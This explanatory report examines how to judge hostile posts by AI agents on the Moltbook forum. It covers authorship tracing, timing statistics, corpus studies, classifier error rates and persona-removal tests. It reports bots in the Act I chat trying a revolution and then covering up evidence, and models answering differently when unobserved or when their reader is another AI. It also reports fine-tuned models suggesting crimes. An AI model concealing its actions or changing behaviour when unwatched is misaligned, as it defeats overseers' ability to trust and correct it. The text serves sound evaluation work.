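Act I was a 2024 project by Janus, who had earlier described language models as simulators. It put several models in a shared chat with people and encouraged them all to interact. In one episode, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* (2026), the bots tried to stage a revolution, got "cold feet", and then tried to cover up the evidence.

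This case sounds the most like scheming of the six because it includes an attempt at concealment. Platformer describes it in a single sentence, without giving the bots' messages, their instructions or a cause. We would need to know whether anyone had suggested a revolution, what the bots could have done besides post messages, and from whom they were hiding the evidence in a chat that included humans. A failed uprising followed by a guilty cover-up is also a familiar story, which models trained on human writing could easily continue. Platformer argues that we can learn something about how well bots are aligned from the way they talk, though it does not claim that these bots had desires like ours. The argument is reasonable in general, but it doesn't settle what happened in Act I, so the case is best left unclassified.

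### From six cases to a starting estimate

Without Act I, there are two misreadings, three faults and no stable aims. Five cases are too few to conclude that the chance of a stable aim is zero. Laplace's correction for small samples adds one imaginary case to each outcome before calculating the shares. This gives 3/8 for a misreading, 4/8 for a fault and 1/8, or 12.5%, for a stable aim. Counting the Facebook bots or ChaosGPT as faults would change the first two figures but not the last.

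Five cases are too few to estimate precisely how often such alarms involve a stable aim. Even if 40% did, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing none in five cases.

The 12.5% already reflects the hostile talk, because the five cases are on the list for talk that alarmed people. The 5% in the earlier example was an estimate from before the agent had posted anything. An evaluator who starts from 12.5% therefore shouldn't raise it because an agent has posted a rant. Other evidence, such as hostility that continues under a neutral prompt, can still change the estimate.

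The 12.5% figure may be too low. A system that had a stable aim and hid it would not have become famous for its talk, so it would not be among these cases. The developers also did not look very hard for a stable aim. Microsoft and xAI wanted to stop the offensive output, and neither reported testing whether a single aim persisted across unrelated settings. Both companies had an interest in finding a narrow cause that they could fix.

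The age of the earlier systems is another reason that an absence of stable aims in them is weak evidence about Moltbook's agents. Tay and the Facebook bots came before the large language models that run today's agents. Sydney's designers cleared its conversations and gave it no way to send email, so it had little opportunity to pursue a long-term goal. ChaosGPT had tools but used them poorly. Moltbook's agents ran on better models and could carry on from one day to the next.

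On the other hand, the 12.5% figure may be too high for an ordinary hostile post, though it is a fair starting point for a case as striking as these. These cases became famous because they were unusually alarming, and much of the figure comes from the imaginary case in the calculation.

The estimate for a fault is more reliable because it rests on cases where developers found a problem and fixed it. An evaluator who sees a new manifesto from an agent should check the agent's instructions and the messages it had just read, since Microsoft and xAI found much of their trouble there. But those developers ran the systems themselves and could usually tell that a machine had produced the words, while Moltbook's readers had to establish that first.

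## Finding out who wrote the posts

Moltbook allowed only agents to post, but in its first weeks it had no way to enforce this. A post could come from a person, a script, an agent following a person's order, or an agent acting on its own schedule, and all four looked the same on the page. Researchers tried to tell them apart by tracing individual posts to their owners and looking for patterns in the timing of thousands of posts.

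### How people could shape a post

The most direct way to find out whether people could write the posts was to pose as an agent by sending the site the same commands that agents use. Wiz did so with an ordinary web request and found that the site could not distinguish an AI from a human with a script. A Wired reporter also got in fairly easily with ChatGPT's help, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* Later in February the site added a puzzle that language models solve faster than people can, but a person can give the puzzle to a chatbot and then post anything.

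Owners could also tell their agents to post on a subject, or write a character file that made such posts likely. Fortune (2026) pointed out that many posts may simply reflect what users told their bots to say. The site's SKILL.md file, which every agent downloaded, also suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, ask for advice on a tricky problem, or start a discussion about agent life. An agent that wrote about its own existence may have been following one of these suggestions, though Li found that only about 3% of posts matched the suggested topics.

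One person could also run many accounts, so fifty accounts denouncing humanity could all have the same owner. Wiz counted about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. If that total included the million accounts that Gal Nagli's agent had registered, the other owners averaged about 30 each. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", but the count doesn't measure how closely owners directed their agents.

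Li found a clear example of such a fleet. Four accounts, including EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of all the comments collected up to 5 February. Nearly all of their comments with a usable date were posted that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li attributed all four to a single operator. Their comments later turned out to be more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which is some evidence against a single operator, but independent agents would be unlikely to comment so close together in time.

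Finally, the open database let anyone post as any agent or rewrite its posts. Wiz could still rewrite posts after the site's first fix blocked access to the agents' tokens. Nagli told Fortune that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. Wiz reported no case of anyone planting a manifesto this way. But the database was open during the days when the most alarming posts appeared, so even an honest owner could not be sure that their agent had written everything posted under its name.

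### Tracing the screenshots

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. In a summary quoted by 9to5Mac, he said that two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps and that the third showed a post that did not exist. One of those two posts proposed that agents create their own language, and Reason (2026) reported that it came from a bot whose owner was promoting an app for messages between AIs.

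This is good evidence of a motive, because an owner who sells private messaging for agents gains from a public scare about agents wanting privacy. Few readers of the screenshots knew about the connection. But 9to5Mac went too far in calling the posts Stewart checked fake, since two of them were on the site and their agents may have written the text. Reason wrote only that the missing post may never have existed, and someone could have deleted it. Stewart checked only posts about secrecy, so the check doesn't show who wrote the manifesto from the account named "evil".

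### Reading the gaps between posts

Tracing posts one at a time is slow, and Li wanted a method that would work on the whole forum. An OpenClaw agent left to itself visits Moltbook on a timer, at intervals of at least four hours, while an owner can order a post at any moment. Regular gaps between an account's posts should therefore suggest a timer, and irregular gaps a person. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

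CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Two authors might both post every four hours on average. If one leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.07 hours and the CoV is about 0.02. If the other leaves gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 15 hours, a burst of posts and then a long silence, the standard deviation is about 6.4 hours and the CoV is about 1.6. Because the CoV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, it can be used to compare the regularity of an account that posts hourly with that of one that posts daily.

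Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and a CoV above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Among the 7,807 authors with at least three posts, 26.5% were below 0.5, 36.7% were in between and 36.8% were above 1.0. The remaining 14,213 authors, nearly two thirds of the total, had too few posts for Li to classify.

Li then searched for the first account to raise each of six viral themes. The right-hand column below comes from a later version of the paper, which covers posts up to 10 February.

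| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in the theme's share of posts across the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Anti-human posts | Mixed (CoV 0.881) | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" | Too few posts to classify | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify | 1.6-fold |

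None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". But only four of the accounts that started the themes had posted enough to be classified. If we drew four accounts at random from the 7,807, the chance that none was in the autonomous class would be about 29%, so the result is weak evidence that viral themes began differently from everything else on the site.

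Another problem with the anti-human theme is that Li found its first author by keyword. The keywords included "obsolete" and "humans are", so "The humans are screenshotting us", a complaint about being misread, would count as anti-human. The first account to match may therefore have written nothing hostile. Li also did not trace the "evil" manifesto itself.

### Other causes of irregular timing

The timer makes an agent visit the forum, but the agent may read without posting. Suppose an agent visits every four hours and posts on a random 22% of its visits, without prompting from its owner. In the long run, its CoV will be the square root of 1 − 0.22, or about 0.88, which is almost exactly the score of the first anti-human author. A person posting by hand could get the same score, so the mixed class is little help in identifying who wrote the posts.

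Interruptions can cause an agent that otherwise posts at regular intervals to be classified as human-influenced. OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, so an agent stops posting when its owner switches the machine off. The forum's shutdown also stopped every agent from posting. An agent with ten gaps of 4 hours and one gap of 44 hours has a CoV of about 1.5, even if no one did anything to it except reconnect it. Li's description of the method includes no correction for this.

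Short histories cause errors in the other direction. An author with three posts has only two gaps, and two gaps are often similar by chance. Someone who posted three times at random would be classed as autonomous between 35% and 50% of the time, depending on which standard formula for the deviation Li used. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found that the median account's visible activity lasted 2.48 minutes, far too short to show a four-hour rhythm.

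A low CoV doesn't rule out human influence either. If an owner gives an agent a villain's character file and then leaves it alone, it will post its rants at regular intervals, and Li's method will label them autonomous. People can also schedule their own posts, as Li acknowledged.

Even a correct label would not answer the evaluator's question. When an owner orders a manifesto against humanity, the model still writes it and could have refused. The post therefore shows what the model will agree to write, but it is only weak evidence about the model's disposition. A post typed by a person is no evidence about the model. Both kinds of post would tend to appear at irregular times, so the CoV can't distinguish them.

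### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li's best idea was to treat the forum's shutdown in early February as an unplanned experiment. Owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards, so Li reasoned that posts which depended on continued human effort would become rarer, while posts that agents produced by themselves would persist. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.14% afterwards, the largest drop of any theme. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of authors overall.

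The fall is evidence that anti-human posting depended on people in some way. However, agents whose owners had never told them what to post also needed to be reconnected. An owner might have set up an agent as a villain for a joke in January, watched it for a day, got bored, and not bothered to reconnect it after the shutdown. Its anti-human posts would disappear just as they would if he had been dictating them.

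The rest of the forum changed at the same time. Casual social posts fell by 59.8%, technical posts rose by 33.4%, and promotion grew from 20.1% to 28.0% of posts. In the longer data set all six themes became rarer, including "my human", which fell 3.9-fold. Li attributed that fall to a disruption to the site's suggested topics, not to owners who had stopped prompting. Li may be right, but then a steep fall alone can't show that owners had been prompting the anti-human posts.

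The 87.7% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. Any account that posted both before and after the shutdown has a gap of about two days in its record, which raises its CoV. Accounts that returned quickly would therefore tend to look irregular no matter who was running them.

The shutdown's uncertain start date is also a problem. Li's "before" period ends at 17:35 UTC on 31 January, about 68 hours before the restart. If the shutdown lasted 44 hours, the period ends a day too early and omits some of the forum's busiest hours.

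### Whether the posts were "overwhelmingly human-driven"

The conclusion sounds firmer in the later version of the paper. With 226,938 posts and a minimum of five per author, Li put 15.3% of classifiable authors in the autonomous class, 29.9% in the middle and 54.8% in the human-influenced class. In this version, the anti-human share of posts fell to 0.06% after the restart. Li also moved the anti-human theme from "mixed" to "likely human-seeded". The first author's CoV had not changed, but under a new rule a theme qualified if its share of posts fell more than twofold, whatever the timing of its first author's posts.

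Some of the evidence for the method did not hold up in a larger data set. In the first version, accounts whose owners had no Twitter followers made up 18.3% of the most regular authors and 28.5% of the least regular. Li took this, along with a similar pattern in the posts' content, as independent confirmation that irregular timing indicates human involvement. In the larger data set, neither signal was meaningfully related to timing, which left the shutdown as the main validation. Li's account of the restart is also inconsistent. Li writes in one passage that the human-influenced agents returned first, and in another that agents on timers resumed before the human operators did because those agents needed no reconfiguration.

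Li acknowledges that there was no set of posts of known authorship to test the method on, and that errors may remain because Li worked with AI tools under extreme time pressure. Some of the paper's arguments for human authorship are also weak. Li thought the first consciousness post, which linked error correction in quantum computing to neuroscience, was too sophisticated for an untrained system and pointed to careful human composition. But the agents ran on highly trained models, which easily produce essays like that.

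"Overwhelmingly human-driven" is therefore too strong for the anti-human posts. People had a hand in everything on the forum, since every agent had an owner and a set of instructions, but Li has not shown that people wrote or ordered most of the anti-human posts. That may still be true, since Stewart's tracing makes it plausible for the posts about secrecy, and attention-seeking owners had more reason to order alarming posts than any others.

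The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how harmful content spreads online, examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days and judged authorship "fundamentally ambiguous", in the words that Li quotes. Li objected that the ambiguity was a problem better tools could solve, not a conclusion. Price and colleagues in effect sided with the institute, holding that public traces cannot show how much of the agents' behaviour was prompted and how much was autonomous. They declined to make claims about who wrote what. By contrast, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop, an assumption that Wiz had already shown to be unreliable.

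The institute is right about most single posts, including the manifesto, but Li's tools work better on large patterns. Li used timing to identify the four accounts that commented seconds apart, and compared texts to find 118 identical posts with the slogan "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans". Those posts came from accounts with very irregular timing, and Li reasonably classed them as spam. A reader who saw only one of them might have taken it for a call to revolt. Price and colleagues found that 54.8% of posts fell within six hours of the day. Timers would spread posts more evenly, so people probably had a large influence on when agents posted, though a few very busy days could have produced some of the same bunching.

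### The records that would settle it

Moltbook's public interface gave researchers each post's text, time and account name. To find out who wrote a post, an investigator would need records that the site, the account's owner and the model's provider hold separately.

The site's server log could show which machine sent the post and which token it used. If an unfamiliar machine sent it while the database was open, a stranger might have written it. The agent framework's log, if the owner kept one, could show whether a timer or a message from the owner started the agent's turn. It could also show the model's full input, including the other posts it had just read. The provider's log could confirm that a model produced the words and identify the exact version. If the words appear in no model's output, a person or a simple script probably supplied them. If a model did produce them, its input shows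 whether anyone asked for them.

An owner can connect OpenClaw to any of several models and switch models later, so a hostile post can't count as evidence against a particular model until someone knows which one wrote it.

An investigator who can get only one of these records should ask for the full input. It would show whether the owner had asked the agent to play a villain. The investigator could also use it to regenerate the post with and without the character file, which can't be done with timing data.

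## Measuring how common hostile talk is

An evaluator who knows who wrote one hostile post still needs a base rate to judge whether such posts were normal on the forum. A base rate is how often something occurs in the whole body of messages, before anyone selects from it. Screenshots can't provide one because people share them for being alarming. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 646 anti-human posts among 137,485 from Moltbook's first nine days. That is fewer than one post in 200, but enough for a new screenshot every 20 minutes on average throughout the period.

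### Why votes are no better than screenshots

Votes are an uncertain guide to what agents liked, because it is unclear how many even the "evil" manifesto received. We Got This Covered, relying on The Sun, reported more than 111,380 upvotes. A commenter under the LessWrong post *36,000 AI Agents Are Now Speedrunning Civilization* said it had 44,000. In the archive that Zhang and colleagues used, the manifesto had a score of 190. It also had 2,966 comments there, so the low score probably doesn't come from a snapshot taken before the post became famous. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten most upvoted posts from before 1 February. The manifesto is not on the list, although 111,380 votes would have put it fifth.

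Votes were also easy to inflate. An agent called CircuitDreamer described a flaw in the voting system and posted working code that exploited it by sending 50 vote requests at once. The flaw was a race condition, which can let several requests through before the site has recorded the first. The highest-scoring post in the archive, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 points, about 27 for every agent in the data, and the runner-up had ten fewer. The next two came from EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, which Ning Li's timing study attributed to a single operator. Yet when Scott Alexander looked at the site for Astral Codex Ten, he saw only one or two upvotes on each post.

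Even an honest upvote was weak evidence of agreement, because agents upvoted almost everything. In the most popular communities, Jiang and colleagues found more than 100 upvotes for every downvote. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that the ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious messages received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

Upvotes were also highly concentrated. The top 10% of posts took 96.64% of them, according to a study by Wang and colleagues cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) suggests that the site's "hot page" contributed to this inequality by showing agents posts that were already popular. Someone who read only the top posts would have seen a small and peculiar part of the forum. Most of the top ten posts in Jiang and colleagues' list are mock coronations or cryptocurrency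 promotions. One of them, "$SHIPYARD - We Did Not Come Here to Obey", had 104,895 upvotes and sounds like a call to revolt, but $SHIPYARD is a crypto token.

### What the corpus studies counted

Researchers who downloaded posts in bulk avoided most of this selection. Besides the studies already mentioned, *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) searched for harmful content, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examined Moltbook's first three and a half days. The bulk studies differ a good deal in method, and few measured hostility to humans directly.

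| Study | Sample and period | How it sorted messages | Human check of labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts by 27,269 agents, 28 January to 5 February | Keywords | None reported | Pro-human 9.92%, anti-human 0.47% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts, 27 to 31 January | GPT-5.2 with a written codebook | Two people labelled 381 posts | Toxic 10.44%, manipulative 6.71%, malicious 1.43% |
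| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 28 January to 13 February | A language model with written definitions | Experts reviewed about 400 posts | Toxic 3.7%, manipulative 12.88%, malicious 1.48% |
| Li and colleagues | 122,438 posts, to 4 February | Clusters of English titles; ready-made sentiment and emotion classifiers | Two authors named the 150 clusters; no check of sentiment reported | Identity and consciousness 30.87%, negative 9.94%, angry 1.59% |
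| Holtz | 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments, 27 to 31 January | Keywords proposed by an AI assistant | None reported | Identity 68.1% of distinct messages; no category for hostility |

Zhang and colleagues found 13,644 pro-human posts and 646 anti-human posts, a ratio of about 21 to one. About 90% of posts were neither. The researchers warn that keyword searches may count too many posts or too few, and their own cryptocurrency figure is an example. A cryptocurrency keyword appeared in 55.5% of posts, but one of the keywords was "MOLT", which is part of the site's name.

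A single operator can also change the ratio substantially. On 31 January, two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, posted 5,295 messages with the "No more humans" slogan, of which Li's timing study had found only 118. 10a Labs found that 4,999 of the messages went up in a single minute, and thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts. Since Zhang and colleagues counted only 646 anti-human posts, either their archive lacked most of these messages or their keywords missed them. Adding them would cut the ratio from 21 to 1 to about 2 to 1, even though the other agents' posts would be the same.

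The flood probably distorted Jiang and colleagues' results too. In their data, the share of harmful posts peaked at 66.71% at 16:00 UTC on 31 January, and Hackerclaw's main burst came at 16:06. Their sample includes 4,535 near-identical posts from that account, about a tenth of the total. If GPT-5.2 rated all of these as toxic or worse, removing them would cut the share of such posts from 18.6% to 9.3%.

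A post can be classed as "toxic" or "manipulative" without being hostile to humans. Jiang and colleagues' example of a toxic post is an agent mocking another for begging for upvotes. Their manipulative class includes anti-human rhetoric, but also love-bombing, fear appeals and demands for obedience. Their example is an invitation to join an AI religion whose holders "shall be spared" when Skynet rises. 10a Labs used very similar definitions and got almost the same total for the three harmful classes, 18.3%, but put far fewer posts in the toxic class and far more in the manipulative one. Some of that difference may be real, because its data run two weeks longer. However, its reviewers disagreed with the classifier most often about the manipulative class, and 10a Labs warns that the class may include too much.

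Sentiment is an even looser substitute for hostility, because a bug report can be negative without any ill will, and a calm proposal to escape human control could count as neutral. In Li and colleagues' results, 12.23% of posts about building and repairing code were negative, compared with 10.82% of posts about consciousness and identity. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness. It reports 248 negative posts out of 3,050, or about 8%, based on sentiment analysis done with help from an AI agent.

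Estimates of how much agents wrote about themselves vary so much with the definition used that they could support describing the forum as either obsessed with its own existence or mostly interested in other things. Holtz's 68.1% includes any message with a word such as "think", "feel" or "self", so "I think the login is broken" would count as identity talk. Holtz calls the method exploratory. Li and colleagues put the theme at 30.87% from titles alone, and Jiang and colleagues, who gave each post one main topic, put it at 11.08%.

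### When most of the flags are wrong

People find hostility harder to label than topic. Jiang and colleagues measured agreement between their two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. On the first 100 posts, kappa was 0.82 for topic but 0.44 for toxicity. Kappa for toxicity rose to 0.75 after the annotators discussed their disagreements, rewrote the guidelines and relabelled the same posts. It was 0.71 on the remaining posts.

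Studies of human social media have found similar difficulties. In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026), two annotators agreed on 85% of items when looking for scapegoating, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.43, compared with 0.82 for dehumanisation. The manifesto's description of humans as a "biological error" should therefore be easier to label consistently than a complaint that humans are to blame for something. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found that language models flagged too many TikTok comments as anti-immigrant, and that annotators could mistake criticism of immigration policy for hostility to immigrants. An agent's objection to being monitored could similarly be mistaken for hostility to humans.

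GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on about 350 of the 381 posts (91.86%). This is a respectable result, but it barely tests whether the model can recognise hostility to humans, because a random sample of 381 posts would contain about two anti-human ones at the rate Zhang and colleagues found.

Even a much better classifier would produce mostly false alarms when hostile posts are rare. Suppose that 300 posts in 100,000 are hostile. A classifier that catches 95% of them will find 285. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,700 posts, it will add 997 false flags. Only 285 of the 1,282 flags, or 22%, are then right:

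(0.003 × 0.95) ÷ (0.003 × 0.95 + 0.997 × 0.01) ≈ 0.22

This classifier labels about 99% of posts correctly. A flag is very strong evidence that a post is hostile, with a likelihood ratio of 95, but only 0.3% of posts are hostile, so only about 22% of flags are correct. If 3% of posts were hostile, about 75% of flags would be correct.

Someone who reported the flags as the rate of hostile talk would give 1.28% when the true rate was 0.3%. In principle the correction is simple:

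true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.3% again. But if the false-positive rate were 1.2% instead of 1%, the same 1,282 flags would imply only about 87 hostile posts. To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, researchers would have to label about 9,500 harmless posts by hand, far more than the samples of about 400 on Moltbook.

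Reading the flagged posts is easier. One person could read 646 or even 1,282 posts in a few days and discard most of the false alarms. 10a Labs had a security expert review the posts its classifier flagged as malicious, but it did not report a similar review of every post in the manipulative class, which included the anti-human posts.

Reading the flagged posts doesn't reveal the hostile posts the classifier missed. In the example it misses only 15, but the evaluator wouldn't know that. If a random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts contained no hostile ones, the rest could still plausibly contain almost 300.

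### What a low rate can show

Despite their faults, the studies are evidence against the claim that Moltbook's agents were generally rebellious. Anti-human posts would be as common as pro-human ones only if Zhang and colleagues had undercounted them by a factor of 20. 10a Labs grouped 4,943 posts with more than 50 comments each, and only 20 of them, or 0.4%, fell into a cluster about human extinction and AI control. The largest cluster, with 294 posts, was about memory. The main exception is the "No more humans" flood, which is evidence of an operator with a script.

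However, the share of posts that are hostile can differ from the share of agents that are hostile, because a few accounts may write many of the posts. *Form Without Function* found that ten accounts produced 20.5% of all the toxic, manipulative and malicious messages in its data. Counting accounts instead of posts would not fully solve the problem, since one operator may run several accounts. Zhang and colleagues found that 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or numbered names. Evaluators who want to know how common hostility is among agents should count operators where possible and report results with and without duplicates.

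The share of posts that are hostile is also a poor measure of how much hostile talk agents read. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that, over 60 days, 72% of posts received no comments and one community, mbc-20, held 180,431 posts. The community's name matches a code in the automated messages that agents posted to create crypto tokens. Removing such messages from the total would raise the percentage of every other kind of post, including hostile ones. A rare post can also reach many agents. The manifesto was one post in 137,485, but its 2,966 comments were equal to almost 1% of all the comments in Zhang and colleagues' archive.

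A low rate also cannot rule out a rare harmful agent. A single agent would be less than 0.004% of the 27,269 in that archive, and it might never post anything hostile. The rate is more useful for noticing change. If the share of anti-human posts tripled after many agents switched to a new model, while the forum and counting method stayed the same, that would be worth investigating. A fall can also be informative, although the cause of the one after Moltbook's shutdown is unclear.

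Friendly posts are also weak evidence of alignment. Developers train models to be pleasant, and Moltbook's instructions encouraged posts about helping humans. A misaligned model with the same training and instructions would probably write such posts about as often as an aligned one, which would put the likelihood ratio close to 1. Friendly posts are no more independent of one another than rants are. The ratio of 21 to 1 describes what agents wrote on one forum in nine days and shouldn't be read as the odds that they were safe.

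## Testing whether the words come from an assigned character

A count of hostile posts can't show why an agent wrote any of them. An evaluator who can run the agent's model again can learn more by changing what the model reads and checking whether the hostility disappears. The test has five steps:

1. Recover everything the model read before it wrote the post.
2. Run the same model with the original character file, then with that file removed, replaced and paraphrased.
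3. Change the stated audience from other agents to humans.
4. Repeat each version often enough to estimate how frequently the model writes something hostile.
5. Give the same input to other models.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, though mainly to study style or privacy, not hostility.

### Recovering what the model read

The character file is only a small part of an agent's input. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) inspected the files of one OpenClaw agent, Corvus, and counted the tokens (the word fragments that models read) in each part of its input. The model received about 25,300 tokens before any forum post. The system prompt made up about 9,600 of these, the tool descriptions 8,000, the agent's Moltbook activity 3,750, its configuration files 3,430, and instructions freshly fetched from Moltbook 500. A typical post of 200 tokens made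 up less than 0.8% of the total.

Dube and colleagues also sorted 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by topic and emotion, and human reviewers checked 200 of each. The posts and comments came from 47,379 agents over 23 days. Topics about the agents themselves made up 10.4% of all topics but 21.3% of posts. Fear was the most common emotion after neutral, but in a sample of about 210 posts the software labelled fearful, only 6.2% were about a concrete technical risk. The largest group, 19.5%, expressed existential anxiety.

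The agents' anxiety about losing their memory has been traced to their files. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md includes the line "Each session, you wake up fresh". One agent complained that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember". The complaint is roughly accurate, but the model had read that it starts each session fresh before it opened the forum.

This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it. A part's share of the input is a poor measure of its influence. Corvus's two identity files came to about 710 tokens, less than 3% of the total, so by that measure they would hardly matter either. Dube and colleagues argue that these files have more influence because they come early in the prompt. But they inspected only one agent and changed nothing in its files. They propose shortening SOUL.md to see whether agents write less about themselves, which would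 be a version of the removal test.

An evaluator also needs the agent's tasks and memory, because a character can come from either. The persona of the agent that reminded a family to pray, for example, seems to have come from that daily task, so deleting SOUL.md alone might have changed little. *Autoreflection* (2026) found that eudaemon_0, whose job was to build a security tool for agents, posted mostly about trust between agents. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that when he asked his own agent whether its Moltbook posts were sincere, it connected them to the files it was debugging for him.

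### Changing the character

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) came close to running the second step on Moltbook itself. They put 13 OpenClaw agents on the forum for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One was a control with the default files. Four had different SOUL.md files, four ran on different models, and four had different operating rules.

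The character files had the largest effect. An agent whose file described a terse oracle averaged 9 words per message, and one whose file described an eager explainer averaged 261, compared with 92 for the control. With the default character, the four other models averaged 96 to 216 words. The "Contrarian" agent used phrases of disagreement at about three times the control's rate (32.7 per 100 sentences against 10.8).

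These results show that a character file can change how an agent writes on a live forum, but they probably overstate the effect. The researchers chose extreme characters and prompted these agents to post "per your SOUL.md personality". The agents on other models got a prompt without that reminder, so the models alone may not explain how those agents differed from the control. Each condition had only one agent, and none had a hostile character. The count of disagreeing phrases doesn't measure hostility, since people can disagree without being hostile, and it included the word "but".

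Someone testing a hostile post should try an empty character file as well as OpenClaw's default file, because the default is not neutral. A third version should describe a dull but friendly character at about the same length as the original, since shortening the input may itself change the output. The tester should also try paraphrases of the original file. If the hostility persists across the paraphrases but disappears with the friendly character, the model was responding to the character rather than to a particular phrase.

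### Changing the audience

On a forum for agents, a model may write differently because it expects no human reader. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, tested whether the recipient affects how often models reveal private data. They gave four models 222 scenarios designed to elicit personal details, and varied the sentence describing the recipient. The models leaked data in 83.3% of cases when the recipient was described as a human and 94.8% when it was described as an AI agent. The difference almost disappeared when the models had to answer in a structured data format.

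A follow-up with GPT-4o added a human software engineer as a third recipient. The model revealed an average of 4.2 items to an ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. The last two figures were too close to tell apart, so the models may have been responding to a technical setting rather than to the absence of humans. An audience test for hostile talk should therefore include a technical human reader and keep the format the same. The effect was also not confirmed on one of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B.

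The social situation also affects what a model says. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for a public answer and a confidential one in the same debate. The two answers took different sides about 3% of the time in the basic set-up. When the character could lose something by disagreeing publicly, such as a sponsor's support, the figure rose to about 40%, with 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers don't treat the confidential answers as the models' true beliefs, and an evaluator shouldn't treat talk between agents that way either.

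Hostility that disappears when humans are reading is not reassuring, because this step can't show whether the model is fitting its style to the forum or concealing something. The change to the prompt also needs careful wording. Covas (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, found that models' vocabulary shifted more under monitoring than with a passive audience, so a prompt that mentions researchers may test the model's reaction to being watched.

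### Repeating the test and reading the results

A model's output varies from run to run, so one friendly answer without the character file proves little. If a model writes nothing hostile in *n* independent runs, its true rate of hostile output could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. A hundred runs with no hostile output are compatible with a rate of 3%, which would have meant about 4,000 hostile posts in the nine-day Moltbook archive. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. The runs should also use several wordings, because a thousand repeats of one neutral prompt would reveal little about how the model responds to other wordings.

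| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Hostility disappears with a neutral character | The assigned character caused it, and the post is weak evidence about the model |
| It disappears only without the tasks, memory or other agents' posts | Something else in the input caused it |
| It disappears under paraphrase | The model reacted to a particular phrase |
| It appears for agents but not for humans | The model adapted to its readers or concealed the hostility from humans |
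| It survives every change, and other models stay friendly | This model probably has a hostile disposition |
| Every model produces it from the same input | The input invites it, or the models learned the same tendency from similar training text |

Without the original input, the evaluator can't make the main comparison. A reconstructed input that produces no hostility may be missing the line that caused the original post. If it does produce hostility, that shows only that such an input could have led the model to write the post. Even an owner who kept SOUL.md may have lost the instructions that the agent fetched from Moltbook that day, or old sessions that OpenClaw has since condensed. The provider may also have withdrawn the model.

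If the model is available, the evaluator can still test it under neutral prompts. The results won't explain the original post, but they will provide evidence about whether the model has a hostile disposition, which is the more important question.

### Models that are hostile without a villain in the prompt

Emergent misalignment is the best evidence that hostile talk can reflect a real change in a model. The term refers to the broadly malicious behavior that appeared in a model trained to write insecure code. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws.

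Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote good and bad answers for code and eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and asked it 44 unrelated questions. They used a GPT-4o grader to screen the responses for intent to harm or control humans and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, and checked samples by hand. Bad answers in any subject produced broad misalignment. Good answers in the same subject did not, so fine-tuning on the subject was not enough by itself to cause it.

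One model, trained only on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user needed money quickly, though no one had assigned it a criminal character. Wang and colleagues got a similar effect when they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers. A "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in its private reasoning. The researchers also linked the effect to features inside GPT-4o.

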